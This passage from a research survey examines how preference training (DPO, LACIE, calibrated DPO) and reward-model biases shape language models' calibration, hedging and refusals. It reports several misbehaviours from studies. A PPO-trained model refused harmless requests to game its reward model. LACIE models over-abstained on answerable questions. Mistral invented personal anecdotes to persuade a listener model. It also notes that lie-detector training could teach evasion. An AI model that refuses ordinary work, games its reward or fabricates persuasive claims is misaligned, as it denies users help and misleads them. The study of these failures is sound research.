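Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that DPO made the models more confident in their own output. But both trained models also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the drop comes from the models outputting FAIL less often in general. The test had 350 problems for the first two models and 250 for the third, so the counts can be recovered. Before training, the model flagged 79 answers, of which 40 were wrong (51%). After training on verdicts, it flagged only 28, but its warnings were more reliable, since 19 of those answers were wrong (68%).

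After training on solutions, only 21 of 52 flagged answers were wrong (40%). This is the clearer sign of harm, but it may only be because the model made fewer errors than before (47, down from 59) and the remaining ones were harder to spot.

The mix of pairs could explain why the verdict model produced FAIL less often. The starting model solves more than four-fifths of these problems, so unless the researchers balanced the verdicts, PASS would have been the preferred verdict in most pairs.

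### What DPO does to probabilities

The probabilities a model assigns can also indicate its confidence, whatever tone it writes in. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) used these probabilities to measure the confidence of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. For questions with fixed options, they divided the probability of the model's choice by the total probability of all the options. For open questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

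They then trained the model on seven tasks, including these yes-or-no judgements. They used the same questions for SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The figures are averages over the tasks.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |

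DPO left the model much worse calibrated than SFT did, but better calibrated than it was at the start. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA the ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172 while accuracy fell by about a point.

SFT and DPO differ because different probabilities minimize their losses. Suppose the model's answers to one kind of question are right 60% of the time. SFT reaches its lowest loss when "Yes" has a probability of 60%. In DPO, "Yes" is preferred to "No" in 60% of the pairs, so the fitted odds are 1.5, and training multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.5 to the power $1/\beta$. Xie and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so the exponent is 20 and the multiplier is about 3,300. A reference model that gave "Yes" and "No" equal probability would end up giving "Yes" a probability of 99.97%.

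The TriviaQA results largely match this prediction. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups, five of which appear below.

| Group, from least confident | SFT: confidence | SFT: accuracy | DPO: confidence | DPO: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 17% | 8% | 0% | 16% |
| 4th | 31% | 23% | 0% | 27% |
| 5th | 46% | 44% | 29% | 42% |
| 6th | 64% | 64% | 100% | 62% |
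| 8th | 86% | 91% | 100% | 87% |

The DPO model jumps from no confidence to certainty near the point where it is right half the time. The starting model made a similar jump at an accuracy of roughly 24% to 34%. DPO therefore moved the jump to a better point but did not make it more gradual.

A jump like this makes confidence hard to use. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up a question whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change increased it from 1.6% to 83.5%, so an operator could choose how cautious the system should be.

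The study is weaker evidence about DPO in general. In the pairs that trained the model to answer GSM8K and TriviaQA questions, the rejected response was an empty string, so these pairs never compared a right answer with a wrong one. Nearly all of the drop in average AUROC also came from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. The empty strings may not have caused the drop, since TriviaQA used them too and its AUROC rose slightly. But a fair test of training on right answers paired with wrong ones would need real wrong answers on both tasks.

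Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, report the opposite order for SFT and DPO. Average ECE in their experiments was 0.112 after SFT, 0.101 after DPO and 0.087 after their own variant of DPO. The variant breaks each response into a small graph of claims and the links that support them. It then changes the loss for each pair to

$$\mathcal{L} = -w\,\log \sigma(\Delta + \gamma\,\Delta s)$$

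Here $\Delta$ is the usual DPO gap between the two responses, $\Delta s$ is the difference between their scores for factual support and sound structure, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly that difference counts. The weight $w$ shrinks, reducing the pair's effect on training, when repeated attempts produce different graphs or when a program that checks the claims gives low-confidence results.

The two sets of results are compatible. Abas and colleagues calculated ECE from the confidence of the claim checker and of a judge model, so their figures don't measure the trained model's stated confidence or the probabilities it assigns. SFT also differed between the studies. Xie and colleagues included direct training on whether the model's own answers were right, while Abas and colleagues used the ordinary SFT stage that comes before preference training. Right-over-wrong pairs don't necessarily damage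 calibration, but DPO doesn't train a model to match its probabilities to how often it is right.

### Matching tone to correctness

A more direct recipe keeps the answer the same within each pair and varies only the tone.

| Answer | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The Suez Canal opened in 1869. | I think it opened in 1869, but I'm not certain. |
| Wrong | I think it opened in 1859, but I'm not certain. | The Suez Canal opened in 1859. |

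As with refusal pairs, training on only one kind of pair teaches a fixed habit. If the answer in every pair is right, a model could satisfy them all by never hedging, and if it is wrong in every pair, by always hedging. With equal numbers of both kinds, the model can lower the loss only by hedging more on answers that are likely to be wrong.

Training on both kinds of pairs, with the confident answer preferred when the model is right and the hedged answer preferred when it is wrong, still teaches the model only two tones. The confident answer wins as often as the model is right, so in a balanced dataset the model learns to sound confident when it is more than 50% likely to be right and unsure when it is less likely. A user would hear the same tone whether the model was 55% or 95% likely to be right.

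Adding more levels of confidence doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose a model can state either 60% or 90% confidence, and each pair favors 90% if the answer is right and 60% if it is wrong. On questions the model gets right 70% of the time, most pairs favor 90%, although 60% is closer to the model's actual accuracy. The pairs don't record that a wrong answer at 90% is a much bigger mistake than a right answer at 60%.

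Weighting the pairs by their effect on the Brier score can restore this information. Stating 90% instead of 60% improves the score by 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15 when the answer is right and worsens it by 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45 when the answer is wrong. Wrong-answer pairs therefore count three times as much as right-answer pairs, and the threshold formula for refusal pairs gives $3/(1+3)$, or 75%, midway between the two levels. Weighting by the Brier score puts the threshold midway between any two levels. A builder could also sample the model's answers to each question repeatedly and prefer whichever stated confidence is closest to the measured accuracy. The two main methods for pairing tone with correctness use neither approach.

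### LACIE and its listener

People convey confidence through more than phrases such as "I'm not certain". Detail, an authoritative manner and personal anecdotes can all make an answer more convincing. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, therefore used a second model as a listener and let it decide how confident each answer sounded. They built the pairs as follows:

1. They took 10,000 TriviaQA questions and sampled ten answers to each from Mistral-7B, with a prompt asking for one or two sentences that reflected the model's confidence.
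2. They extracted the short answer from each response and checked it against the stored answers.
3. They replaced the short answer with a marker, so that the listener, also Mistral-7B, had to judge the phrasing. Without this step, the listener accepted most answers that it had itself produced.
4. The listener gave a probability of accepting each response. Responses above the median, 0.66, counted as accepted, and the others as turned down.
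5. They paired responses to the same question. The best outcomes, ranked equally, were a right answer that the listener accepted and a wrong one that it turned down. A right answer that it turned down came next, and a wrong answer that it accepted came last.

This ranking gives five kinds of pair. The researchers used 2,757 of each, or 13,785 in total.

| Chosen | Rejected | Tone rewarded |
|---|---|---|
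| Right, accepted | Right, turned down | Confident |
| Wrong, turned down | Wrong, accepted | Hedged |
| Right, turned down | Wrong, accepted | Hedged |
| Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Neither |
| Wrong, turned down | Right, turned down | Neither |

The hedged answer is preferred in two kinds of pair and the confident answer in only one, so the dataset favours caution. The last row oddly ranks a wrong answer above a right one when both sound unsure. This seems to have done little harm, because Mistral's accuracy on the questions it attempted was 59% before training and 60% after.

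For comparison, the researchers trained models on pairs that ranked right answers above wrong ones, regardless of whether the listener accepted them. The table averages the results for three base models (versions without chat training): Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. AUROC and ECE use the listener's probability of accepting an answer as the confidence.

| Training pairs | AUROC | ECE | Accepted answers that were right | Abstentions |
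|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.20 | 56% | 9% |
| Right over wrong | 0.62 | 0.20 | 68% | 10% |
| LACIE | 0.75 | 0.13 | 74% | 31% |

Right-over-wrong pairs made the models' tone slightly more informative, although nobody had labelled tone. LACIE had a much larger effect, but its advantage was less consistent for chat models. On the chat version of Llama-3-8B, right-over-wrong pairs gave an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.11, about the same as LACIE's 0.72 and 0.12.

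The same listener labelled the training data and scored the test, so a model could have done well by learning that listener's quirks. The researchers therefore also tested Mistral with people. Five crowd workers saw the untrained model's and the LACIE model's answers to 100 trivia questions, presented as a teammate's, and decided whether to accept each one. The researchers excluded questions the workers already knew the answer to.

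| Answer and decision | Untrained model | LACIE model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, turned down | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, turned down | 10 | 24 |

The workers accepted about half as many wrong answers from the LACIE model and almost as many right ones. Their share of good decisions rose from 52% to 69%. This is the best evidence that matching a model's tone to its correctness can help people, though it comes from five workers and one small model. Some of the improvement may also come from abstentions, which are easy to reject.

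None of the training responses was an abstention, yet the three LACIE models abstained on 25% to 35% of test questions. They may have taken hedging further than any example in the data, much as Geng and colleagues' model did with headings. The abstentions were somewhat selective, since the untrained models correctly answered 33% to 47% of the questions the LACIE models abstained on, compared with 56% to 64% of the others. But the LACIE models also abstained on roughly 15% to 27% of the questions the untrained models had answered correctly, which is a substantial rate of over-refusal.

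Before training, Mistral sometimes supported an answer with an invented memory, such as having seen a film in the cinema. Training can reward this because the preference rule checks only the short answer, so a correct answer can still win if a false anecdote persuades the listener. After training, Mistral gave more detailed answers and was sometimes rude when confident. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason for answering "December" and claimed 100% confidence.

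### Calibrated DPO

LACIE needs stored answers to check whether a response is correct. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoid this requirement by adding confidence scores to ordinary preference pairs. They developed the approach to counter reward models' tendency to rate confident responses higher, then adapted it to DPO.

Each prompt asks for a confidence score from 0 to 10. The researchers attach a random high score (7 to 10) and a random low one (0 to 3) to both responses in the original pair. This produces four versions and two new comparisons. The chosen response with a high score beats the same response with a low score, and the rejected response with a low score beats the same response with a high one. The loss, which they call calibrated DPO, adds these comparisons to the original:

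$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) + \lambda \log \sigma\big(r(y_w, H) - r(y_w, L)\big) + \lambda \log \sigma\big(r(y_l, L) - r(y_l, H)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is DPO's score, $H$ and $L$ are the high and low confidence scores, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new comparisons. The text before the confidence score is identical within each new comparison, so only the confidence score's probability affects the result. The pairs therefore separate tone from content unusually cleanly.

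The labels are less reliable because they record which response was preferred, and nobody checks whether its facts are right. A response may contain a mistake and still be chosen for its style. The researchers kept only pairs with a large gap in quality, which should make such cases rarer. But the model still learns to state high confidence in responses that resemble preferred ones, so its stated confidence matches its accuracy only to the extent that better-rated responses are also more correct.

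They started from a version of Mistral-7B already trained with DPO. They also trained another copy with ordinary DPO on the same chosen and rejected responses, to separate the effect of the confidence scores from that of the extra data. These figures are averages over six benchmarks, with the model either answering directly or reasoning first.

| Further training | Direct: ECE | Direct: AUROC | Reasoning: ECE | Reasoning: AUROC |
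|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.553 | 0.329 | 0.564 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.325 | 0.541 | 0.241 | 0.609 |
| Calibrated DPO | 0.264 | 0.609 | 0.184 | 0.657 |

Ordinary DPO on the same data produced more than half of the fall in ECE. On SciQ, a set of science questions, its ECE for direct answers was 0.015, lower than calibrated DPO's 0.097. Across datasets, ordinary DPO lowered the average ECE of direct answers without improving AUROC, which suggests a general drop in stated confidence. Calibrated DPO improved both measures, so its confidence became more informative, but an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.66 is still weak.

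The model's general ability did not decline. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, barely changed (7.83 to 7.85), and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, rose from 13.4 to 15.9.

Scores from 4 to 6 never appear in the new comparisons, so the comparisons don't show the model when to state 50%. The loss also treats a 7 beating a 3 the same as a 10 beating a 0. The pairs can therefore teach the model whether to raise or lower its confidence, but not by how much.

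### Pairs of wrong answers

For some questions, a builder has no right answer to put in a preference pair. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked in *Varying Shades of Wrong* whether pairs of wrong answers could still be useful. For example, if the shortest route through a network has length 5, a proposed route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11.

They sampled ten answers per question and discarded the correct ones. In most runs, GPT-4o then judged which of the remaining answers were less wrong. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 of these pairs at a time. The four tasks were shortest routes, knowledge puzzles with three blanks, short biographies and common-sense questions. Confidence again means the probability the model assigns to its own response, so the experiment doesn't involve hedged wording.

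Across eight ways of building the pairs, expected calibration error fell by an average of 0.044, but it rose in 9 of the 32 combinations of task and dataset, including half of those for the knowledge puzzles. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points, even though the model had trained only on wrong answers.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the model learned finer distinctions between answers. If so, calibration should have improved more when the judgements of which answer was less wrong were more accurate. The correlation between judgement accuracy and calibration improvement was close to zero (−0.013), although the biographies showed the expected pattern. Training may instead have made the model less sure of everything. That alone would improve calibration on shortest routes, where the original model was right only 14% of the time and had an ECE of 0.649.

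They also compared these wrong-over-wrong pairs with right-over-wrong pairs on three of the tasks. An equal mixture of both kinds lowered ECE by an average of 0.107, compared with 0.059 for right-over-wrong pairs from the same model. The mixture's shortest-route results match those for wrong-over-wrong pairs alone to three decimal places on every measure, which may be a copying error. On the other two tasks, the mixture lowered ECE by an average of 0.083, and right-over-wrong pairs lowered it by 0.090. The results therefore give little support for adding wrong-over-wrong pairs when right answers are available.

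### Telling calibration from a learned tone

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so a lower ECE on one test may mean only that training moved the model's usual level of confidence closer to its accuracy on that test. If the model has learned real calibration, its confidence should still match its accuracy when the topic, difficulty or wording changes.

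Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took the Mistral model they had trained on trivia and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that elicit common misconceptions.

| Training pairs | Truthful answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 99% |
| Right over wrong | 39% | 97% |
| LACIE | 55% | 90% |

TruthfulQA generally counts "I don't know" as uninformative, so extra abstentions can explain only about a third of LACIE's 28-point gain in truthfulness. The rest must come from answers that were more accurate or more carefully phrased. This is encouraging, but the model could also have made fewer false statements by hedging more on every question. Comparing the accuracy of its hedged and confident answers would show whether it hedged selectively.

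Wrong-over-wrong pairs transferred less well. Yao and colleagues trained some models on common-sense questions and tested them on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. They trained others on shortest-route problems and tested them on a different network problem. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by only 0.029 on average. On HellaSwag, four of the eight trained models had a higher ECE than the original model. On the network problem, ECE stayed above 0.5 for all the trained models.

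Leng and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether a model's stated confidence reflects difficulty. With calibrated DPO, their model solved 8% of GSM8K problems when it answered directly, with an ECE of 0.68. Almost any stated confidence is too high at that accuracy, so its average confidence must have been about 76%. When it reasoned first, it solved 62% with an ECE of 0.19, so its average confidence was at most about 81%. Accuracy rose by 54 points while stated confidence rose by at most about five, so the model's confidence hardly reflected how much harder it was to answer directly.

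The object-counting task shows a similar problem. Calibrated DPO lowered ECE from 0.51 to 0.40 for direct answers and from 0.46 to 0.32 with reasoning, but AUROC was only 0.53 and 0.51. The model became less confident but not much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

When Abas and colleagues added harmless distracting text to prompts, expected calibration error (ECE) stayed within 0.01 of its usual value for their method and rose by 0.02 for ordinary DPO. This test is useful, but their confidence figures come from outside checkers, so it doesn't show whether the model's own hedges would be equally stable.

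People disagree about what a hedge means, and one reader may take "I believe" as 60% while another takes it as 80%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents the confidence of a whole answer as a spread of readers' likely interpretations, estimated with several language models. A narrow spread means readers would largely agree. This could show whether a trained model's different hedges correspond to different levels of accuracy, or whether one listener happened to like certain phrases.

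Yeh and colleagues also adjust hedges without preference pairs. They estimate how confident an answer sounds, correct that estimate using the model's past accuracy, find hedging phrases that readers would take to express the corrected level of confidence, and have a language model rewrite the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of question used to fit the correction. The method is a useful baseline for LACIE and calibrated DPO. If a model has learned from preference pairs when it is likely to be wrong, its hedges should stay accurate on new subjects, where a correction fitted to earlier questions may fail.

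## How raters and reward models treat hedging and caution

Most requests to an assistant have no reference answer, so a person or another model has to choose the better response, and that judge's biases enter the data. If the judge favors responses without "I think", the trained model learns to drop the phrase, even when there is good reason to doubt its answer.

### Plain statements score highest

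In an early study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scores expressions of certainty and doubt. They gave it questions about the capitals of countries, with responses in 30 phrasings that language models often use. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average. Statements with a strengthener, such as "I'm certain it's", scored 0.82, and those with a weakener, such as "I think it's", scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened statements gives the plain one a 99.7% chance of being preferred.

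Readers treat plain statements as confident, so the low score for strengtheners doesn't mean that the reward model favours a tone readers take as neutral. When 25 people played a trivia game with an AI partner, they relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengthened ones. When the partner used a weakener, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

In the four preference datasets used to train the reward model, raters also disfavored weakeners, but only slightly. Weakeners appear in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. That corresponds to a score gap of less than 0.4, far below the reward model's gap of 5.89. Training may have amplified the raters' preference. The test responses were also very short,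 so the hedge made up more of the text than it would in a long response.

The comparison of chosen and rejected texts can't show that raters dislike hedging itself. If writers hedge when they know less, hedged texts contain more mistakes, and a rater who cared only about accuracy would also reject them more often. Zhou and colleagues found such a difference in accuracy when they prompted nine chat models to express certainty or doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time.

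They also compared models from before and after reinforcement learning on human preferences. In the GPT-3 and Llama-2 families, the earlier versions used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the later versions did the reverse. This fits the scores, although the developers also changed other things between versions.

Overconfidence also did more lasting damage than excessive caution in a version of the trivia game that gave players feedback after every decision. When the partner gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, players averaged 86% in the rounds where its tone matched its accuracy. When it instead hedged on five right answers, players later averaged 98%.

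### A hedge can outweigh a mistake

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated tone from content by scoring the same answer with and without a hedge. They tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. The models included the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used and the one then leading RewardBench 2, a public leaderboard. They think a judge that can do the task should rank the plain right answer first, then the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer.

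The judges' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the right answer outscored a wrong one. The table gives each model's drop in accuracy and two comparisons against a plain wrong answer. The comparison figures are simple averages over the four benchmarks, and each cell shows the value before and after a correction.

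| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge (points) | Hedged right beats plain wrong | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 → −3.6 | 40% → 49% | 34% → 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 28% → 60% | 5% → 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 53% → 74% | 13% → 64% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 52% → 75% | 26% → 70% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 46% → 72% | 5% → 60% |

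Before the correction, every model ranked a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one about half the time or more, so a builder who used one of them to order such pairs would often mark the confident mistake as the better response. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least, mainly because it was already at about chance level when choosing between plain answers.

The correction requires no retraining. Fein and colleagues recorded each reward model's final-layer activity for hedged and plain versions of a separate set of answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activity $h$ before the model computed its score:

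$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The correction almost eliminated the accuracy loss and barely changed average accuracy on RewardBench 2, but it also weakened a correct preference for plain answers. On questions where the leaderboard model, Skywork-Llama-8B, had ranked the answers correctly, it rightly preferred the plain version to the hedged one 98% of the time before the correction, but only 65% afterwards. On questions where it had ranked the answers wrongly, the figure fell further, from 94% to 39%. The corrected model therefore favours hedges mostly on questions it gets wrong, which is useful, but its preferences are now weak in both directions. Ideally, a reward model would always rank hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones. The corrected models do so 46% to 70% of the time.

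The hedge in this test always had the same wording, so the correction might be specific to that phrase. Results on RewardBench 2 provide modest evidence that it generalises. The correction changed the preferred response in 257 cases, and GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain than the ones they replaced (3.29 out of 10 against 2.40). Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so the effect on a model's own hedging is unknown.

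### Asking for humility

Instructions to raters can produce the opposite bias. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, sometimes hedged too much, saying that a simple question had no single answer and listing several possibilities even when one answer was fairly clear. For example, a pumpkin hit by a high-speed cannonball would very likely explode, but when asked what would happen, the model replied that the answer was not known and depended on factors such as the size of the cannonball.

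Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame for the hedging. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge. The labelers may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model could then have learned to do the same. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this by removing the instruction. The explanation is plausible because labelers can tell from the wording whether a response sounds humble, but they have to find out the correct answer to judge whether the humility is warranted.

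The builders of UltraFeedback, a large open preference dataset rated by GPT-4, gave a similar instruction to the models that wrote the responses. Each of about 256,000 responses was written with a randomly drawn principle in the system prompt, such as helpfulness, honesty or stating a confidence level. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used this random assignment to measure how each principle changed the wording in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of contrastive phrases, which had become much more common in scientific papers.

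The table shows how much each principle raised or lowered the odds that a response contained each phrase, compared with the helpfulness principle. The analysis adjusts for length, the model and the source of the question.

| Phrase | Honesty | Truthfulness | Stating confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not X but Y" | +34% | −3% | −7% |
| "rather than" | +15% | +8% | −15% |
| "instead of" | +13% | +7% | −21% |
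| "not only … but" | −32% | −16% | −28% |

Zamaraeva and colleagues found that models told to be honest more often named a claim in order to reject it, and less often used "not only … but" for emphasis. Telling models to state a confidence level did not increase any of the four kinds of phrase the researchers counted. They interpret the first result as a move towards correcting and disavowing claims. They did not measure hedging or accuracy, and the models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about whether the answers became more honest. It does show that a general request for honesty changes style. If a response written under the honesty principle wins a pair against one written under another principle, training on that pair can also teach the style.

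Judges may also reward the style. In two datasets with human ratings, a response containing "rather than" had 1.24 and 1.37 times the odds of winning, adjusted for length. GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback did not show this preference. Four Skywork reward models, three of which Fein and colleagues also tested, usually scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than with another clause of the same length.

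Such a bias doesn't always carry over to the trained model, however. Tülu 3 8B is an open model with public versions from each stage of training, and its final version used "rather than" no more often than the version after SFT. After measuring a judge's bias, researchers therefore still have to train a model on the judge's preferences and count what changes.

### Refusing to earn a better score

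In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model against a reward model, and the language model became too cautious. They used PPO on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with an ordinary reward model trained on four public preference datasets, one of which concerns safety. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the trained model's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 14.6% to 49.1% after 640 steps and then fell as training continued, a common sign of reward hacking.

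They also published two conversations in which the model refused harmless requests, even though they had used the version with the highest win rate. They present the refusals as reward hacking. The safety data probably taught the reward model to score refusals well, and the language model then learned to earn those scores by refusing ordinary requests too.

Their remedy is to trust the reward model less where its scores are uncertain. Their version outputs a range of plausible scores for each response, with mean $\mu$. The language model then receives

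$$r^* = \mu - \lambda u$$

where $u$ measures how much that range overlaps with the ranges for other responses, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The uncertainty here is the judge's doubt about its own score, which is separate from the language model's doubt about its answer. With $\lambda = 10$, the win rate reached 54.7% at step 960, and the model answered both of the harmless requests. With no penalty, training went about as it had with the ordinary reward model, and with $\lambda = 50$ the model failed to learn a stable strategy.

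Two conversations show that overcaution can arise this way, but not how often it does. Refusal rates on a large set of harmless requests, measured before and after training, would be much stronger evidence. The refusals in these conversations were also about safety rather than missing knowledge, though the two kinds of refusal overlap inside models.

### How one fault produces both failures

Overconfidence and over-hedging can both come from a judge that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for tone, whether the answer is right or wrong. Take a hedged and a plain version of the same answer, and let $a$ be the hedged version's score minus the plain version's. The formula for the language model that best balances score against penalty then gives

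$$\frac{\pi(\text{hedged})}{\pi(\text{plain})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{hedged})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{plain})}\,e^{a/\beta}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with fairly sensible hedging. It hedges 60% of the answers that are likely to be wrong and 10% of those that are likely to be right. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a tone adjustment of half a point, training changes these shares as follows:

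| Judge's treatment of hedges | Likely wrong answers hedged | Likely right answers hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% |
| Subtracts 0.5 | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Adds 0.5 | over 99% | 94% |

A fixed bonus or penalty of half a point for hedging multiplies or divides the odds of hedging by about 148 on every question. Either way, the model then uses the same tone almost everywhere, so its hedges lose nearly all their usefulness to a reader. The same calculation applies to refusals if the judge gives them a fixed bonus or penalty.

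This can happen even if the judge scores content perfectly, as long as its adjustment for tone doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. To keep hedges informative, the adjustment must lower the score of a hedged answer that is right and raise the score of one that is wrong. As with refusal pairs, the ratio of the two amounts then sets how likely the model must be to be right before a plain answer scores better on average. Pairs that match tone to correctness do this, but the judge must find out whether each answer is right, and raters with little time may have only the tone to judge by. A lie detector could help where nobody can check the facts, but training with an imperfect one can make a model either more honest or better at evading detection.

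### Checking the evidence before the wording

Finding out what a model should have said is easier when the builder controls the evidence. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* uses this to order responses by rule, for questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The researchers built their pairs in four steps:

1. They took 100 questions written by experts, each with a supporting passage, and made six sets of passages for every question. Three sets contain the supporting passage and nine others. The remaining three contain ten passages, none of them from the section that covers the topic. The researchers therefore knew in advance which sets could support an answer.
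2. Four open models answered every question from every set, which gave 2,400 responses.
3. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each response as an attempt or an abstention. For attempts, it also labelled whether the passages supported the answer, whether the conclusion matched the expert's, and whether the answer included the essential conditions and exceptions.
4. They compared the responses in pairs. Where the passages lacked the answer, an abstention beat an attempt and nothing else counted. Where the passages contained it, an attempt beat an abstention. Between two attempts, the first difference in support, correctness or completeness, in that order, decided the winner. They discarded ties.

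Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 had a winner.

| What decided the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Attempt beat an unnecessary abstention | 610 |
| Abstention beat an attempt without evidence | 347 |
| Support | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

Tone hardly matters in this scheme. A response such as "The context is limited, but the answer is likely no" counts as an attempt, so the hedge doesn't help it when the evidence is missing or hurt it when the evidence is there. The judge's instructions also discourage InstructGPT's habit, because "It depends on the facts" counts as wrong when the expert's answer is a conditional yes. But pairs that ignore tone can't teach a model when a hedge would be useful.

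A model still labels the responses, but on narrower questions than which one is better. When the researchers repeated the labelling with three other judges, agreement was 99.9% on whether a response was an attempt. Agreement on support was weaker, at 84.3%, compared with the 74.7% expected by chance. Of the pairs, 91.7% kept their order and 1.2% reversed.

Because of the order of the checks, any attempt, even a wrong one, beats an abstention when the passages contain the answer. Roughly a fifth of the attempts in these conditions were unsupported, wrong or incomplete, so some of the 610 pairs probably reward a bad answer over an honest admission that the model couldn't find a good one.

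The researchers used DPO to turn language models into judges that score a response by its log-probability. The clearest results come from ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark whose pairs also depend on supplied text. The table gives the share of refusal pairs that each judge ordered correctly. The trained judge learned from the legal pairs and from the benchmark's separate training pairs.

| Judge | Evidence missing: abstention preferred | Evidence present: answer preferred |
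|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 2% | 70% |
| Ministral-8B, untrained | 30% | 74% |
| Ministral-8B after DPO | 78% | 93% |

The Skywork reward model almost never preferred an abstention when the evidence was missing, so a language model trained against it would learn to answer anyway. DPO improved Ministral on both kinds of pair, so it didn't just shift the judge towards abstention. Accuracy across the whole benchmark rose from 56.8% to 72.7% with DPO, but only to 60.3% with SFT on the same chosen responses.

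The results on the legal pairs are larger but harder to interpret.

| Training pairs | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| General | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Legal | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General and legal | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Legal, rewritten | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General and legal, rewritten | 81.4% | 84.9% |

In the original legal pairs, abstentions averaged about 11 tokens and the answers opposite them about 100, so a judge could choose between them by length. The researchers had a model rewrite the short responses to make the lengths more similar, and accuracy rose by more than 15 points. But the rewriting also replaced unnecessary refusals that had lost to an answer with confident answers that ignored the passages. No refusal loses to an answer in the rewritten legal pairs, so a judge could get every remaining refusal pair right by always favouring abstention. The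 test pairs went through the same rewriting, so the legal test couldn't detect this bias. The general pairs still include rejected refusals, which may explain why the judge trained on both sets shows no such bias on ContextualJudgeBench.

A judge can score an answer's form regardless of its truth. In a test on yes-or-no questions about US housing law, Ministral preferred "Yes" almost every time before training, so it was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was yes and on 0.3% of the others. After DPO, the figures were 60.7% and 74.2%. The test covered these models only as judges, so it doesn't show whether a language model trained on their scores would abstain at the right times.

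## Partial answers paired with full ones

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims. Replying "I don't know" would discard the true ones, and hedging the whole answer would cast doubt on them. To avoid both problems, whoever builds the preference pairs has to decide how the preferred response should handle each doubtful claim.

### One biography, three repairs

Suppose a model writes two sentences about Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat behind the Suez Canal. The sentences make five claims, and two are false. The model gives his birthplace as Paris instead of Versailles and his year of death as 1898 instead of 1894.

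| Version | Text | True | False | Hedged |
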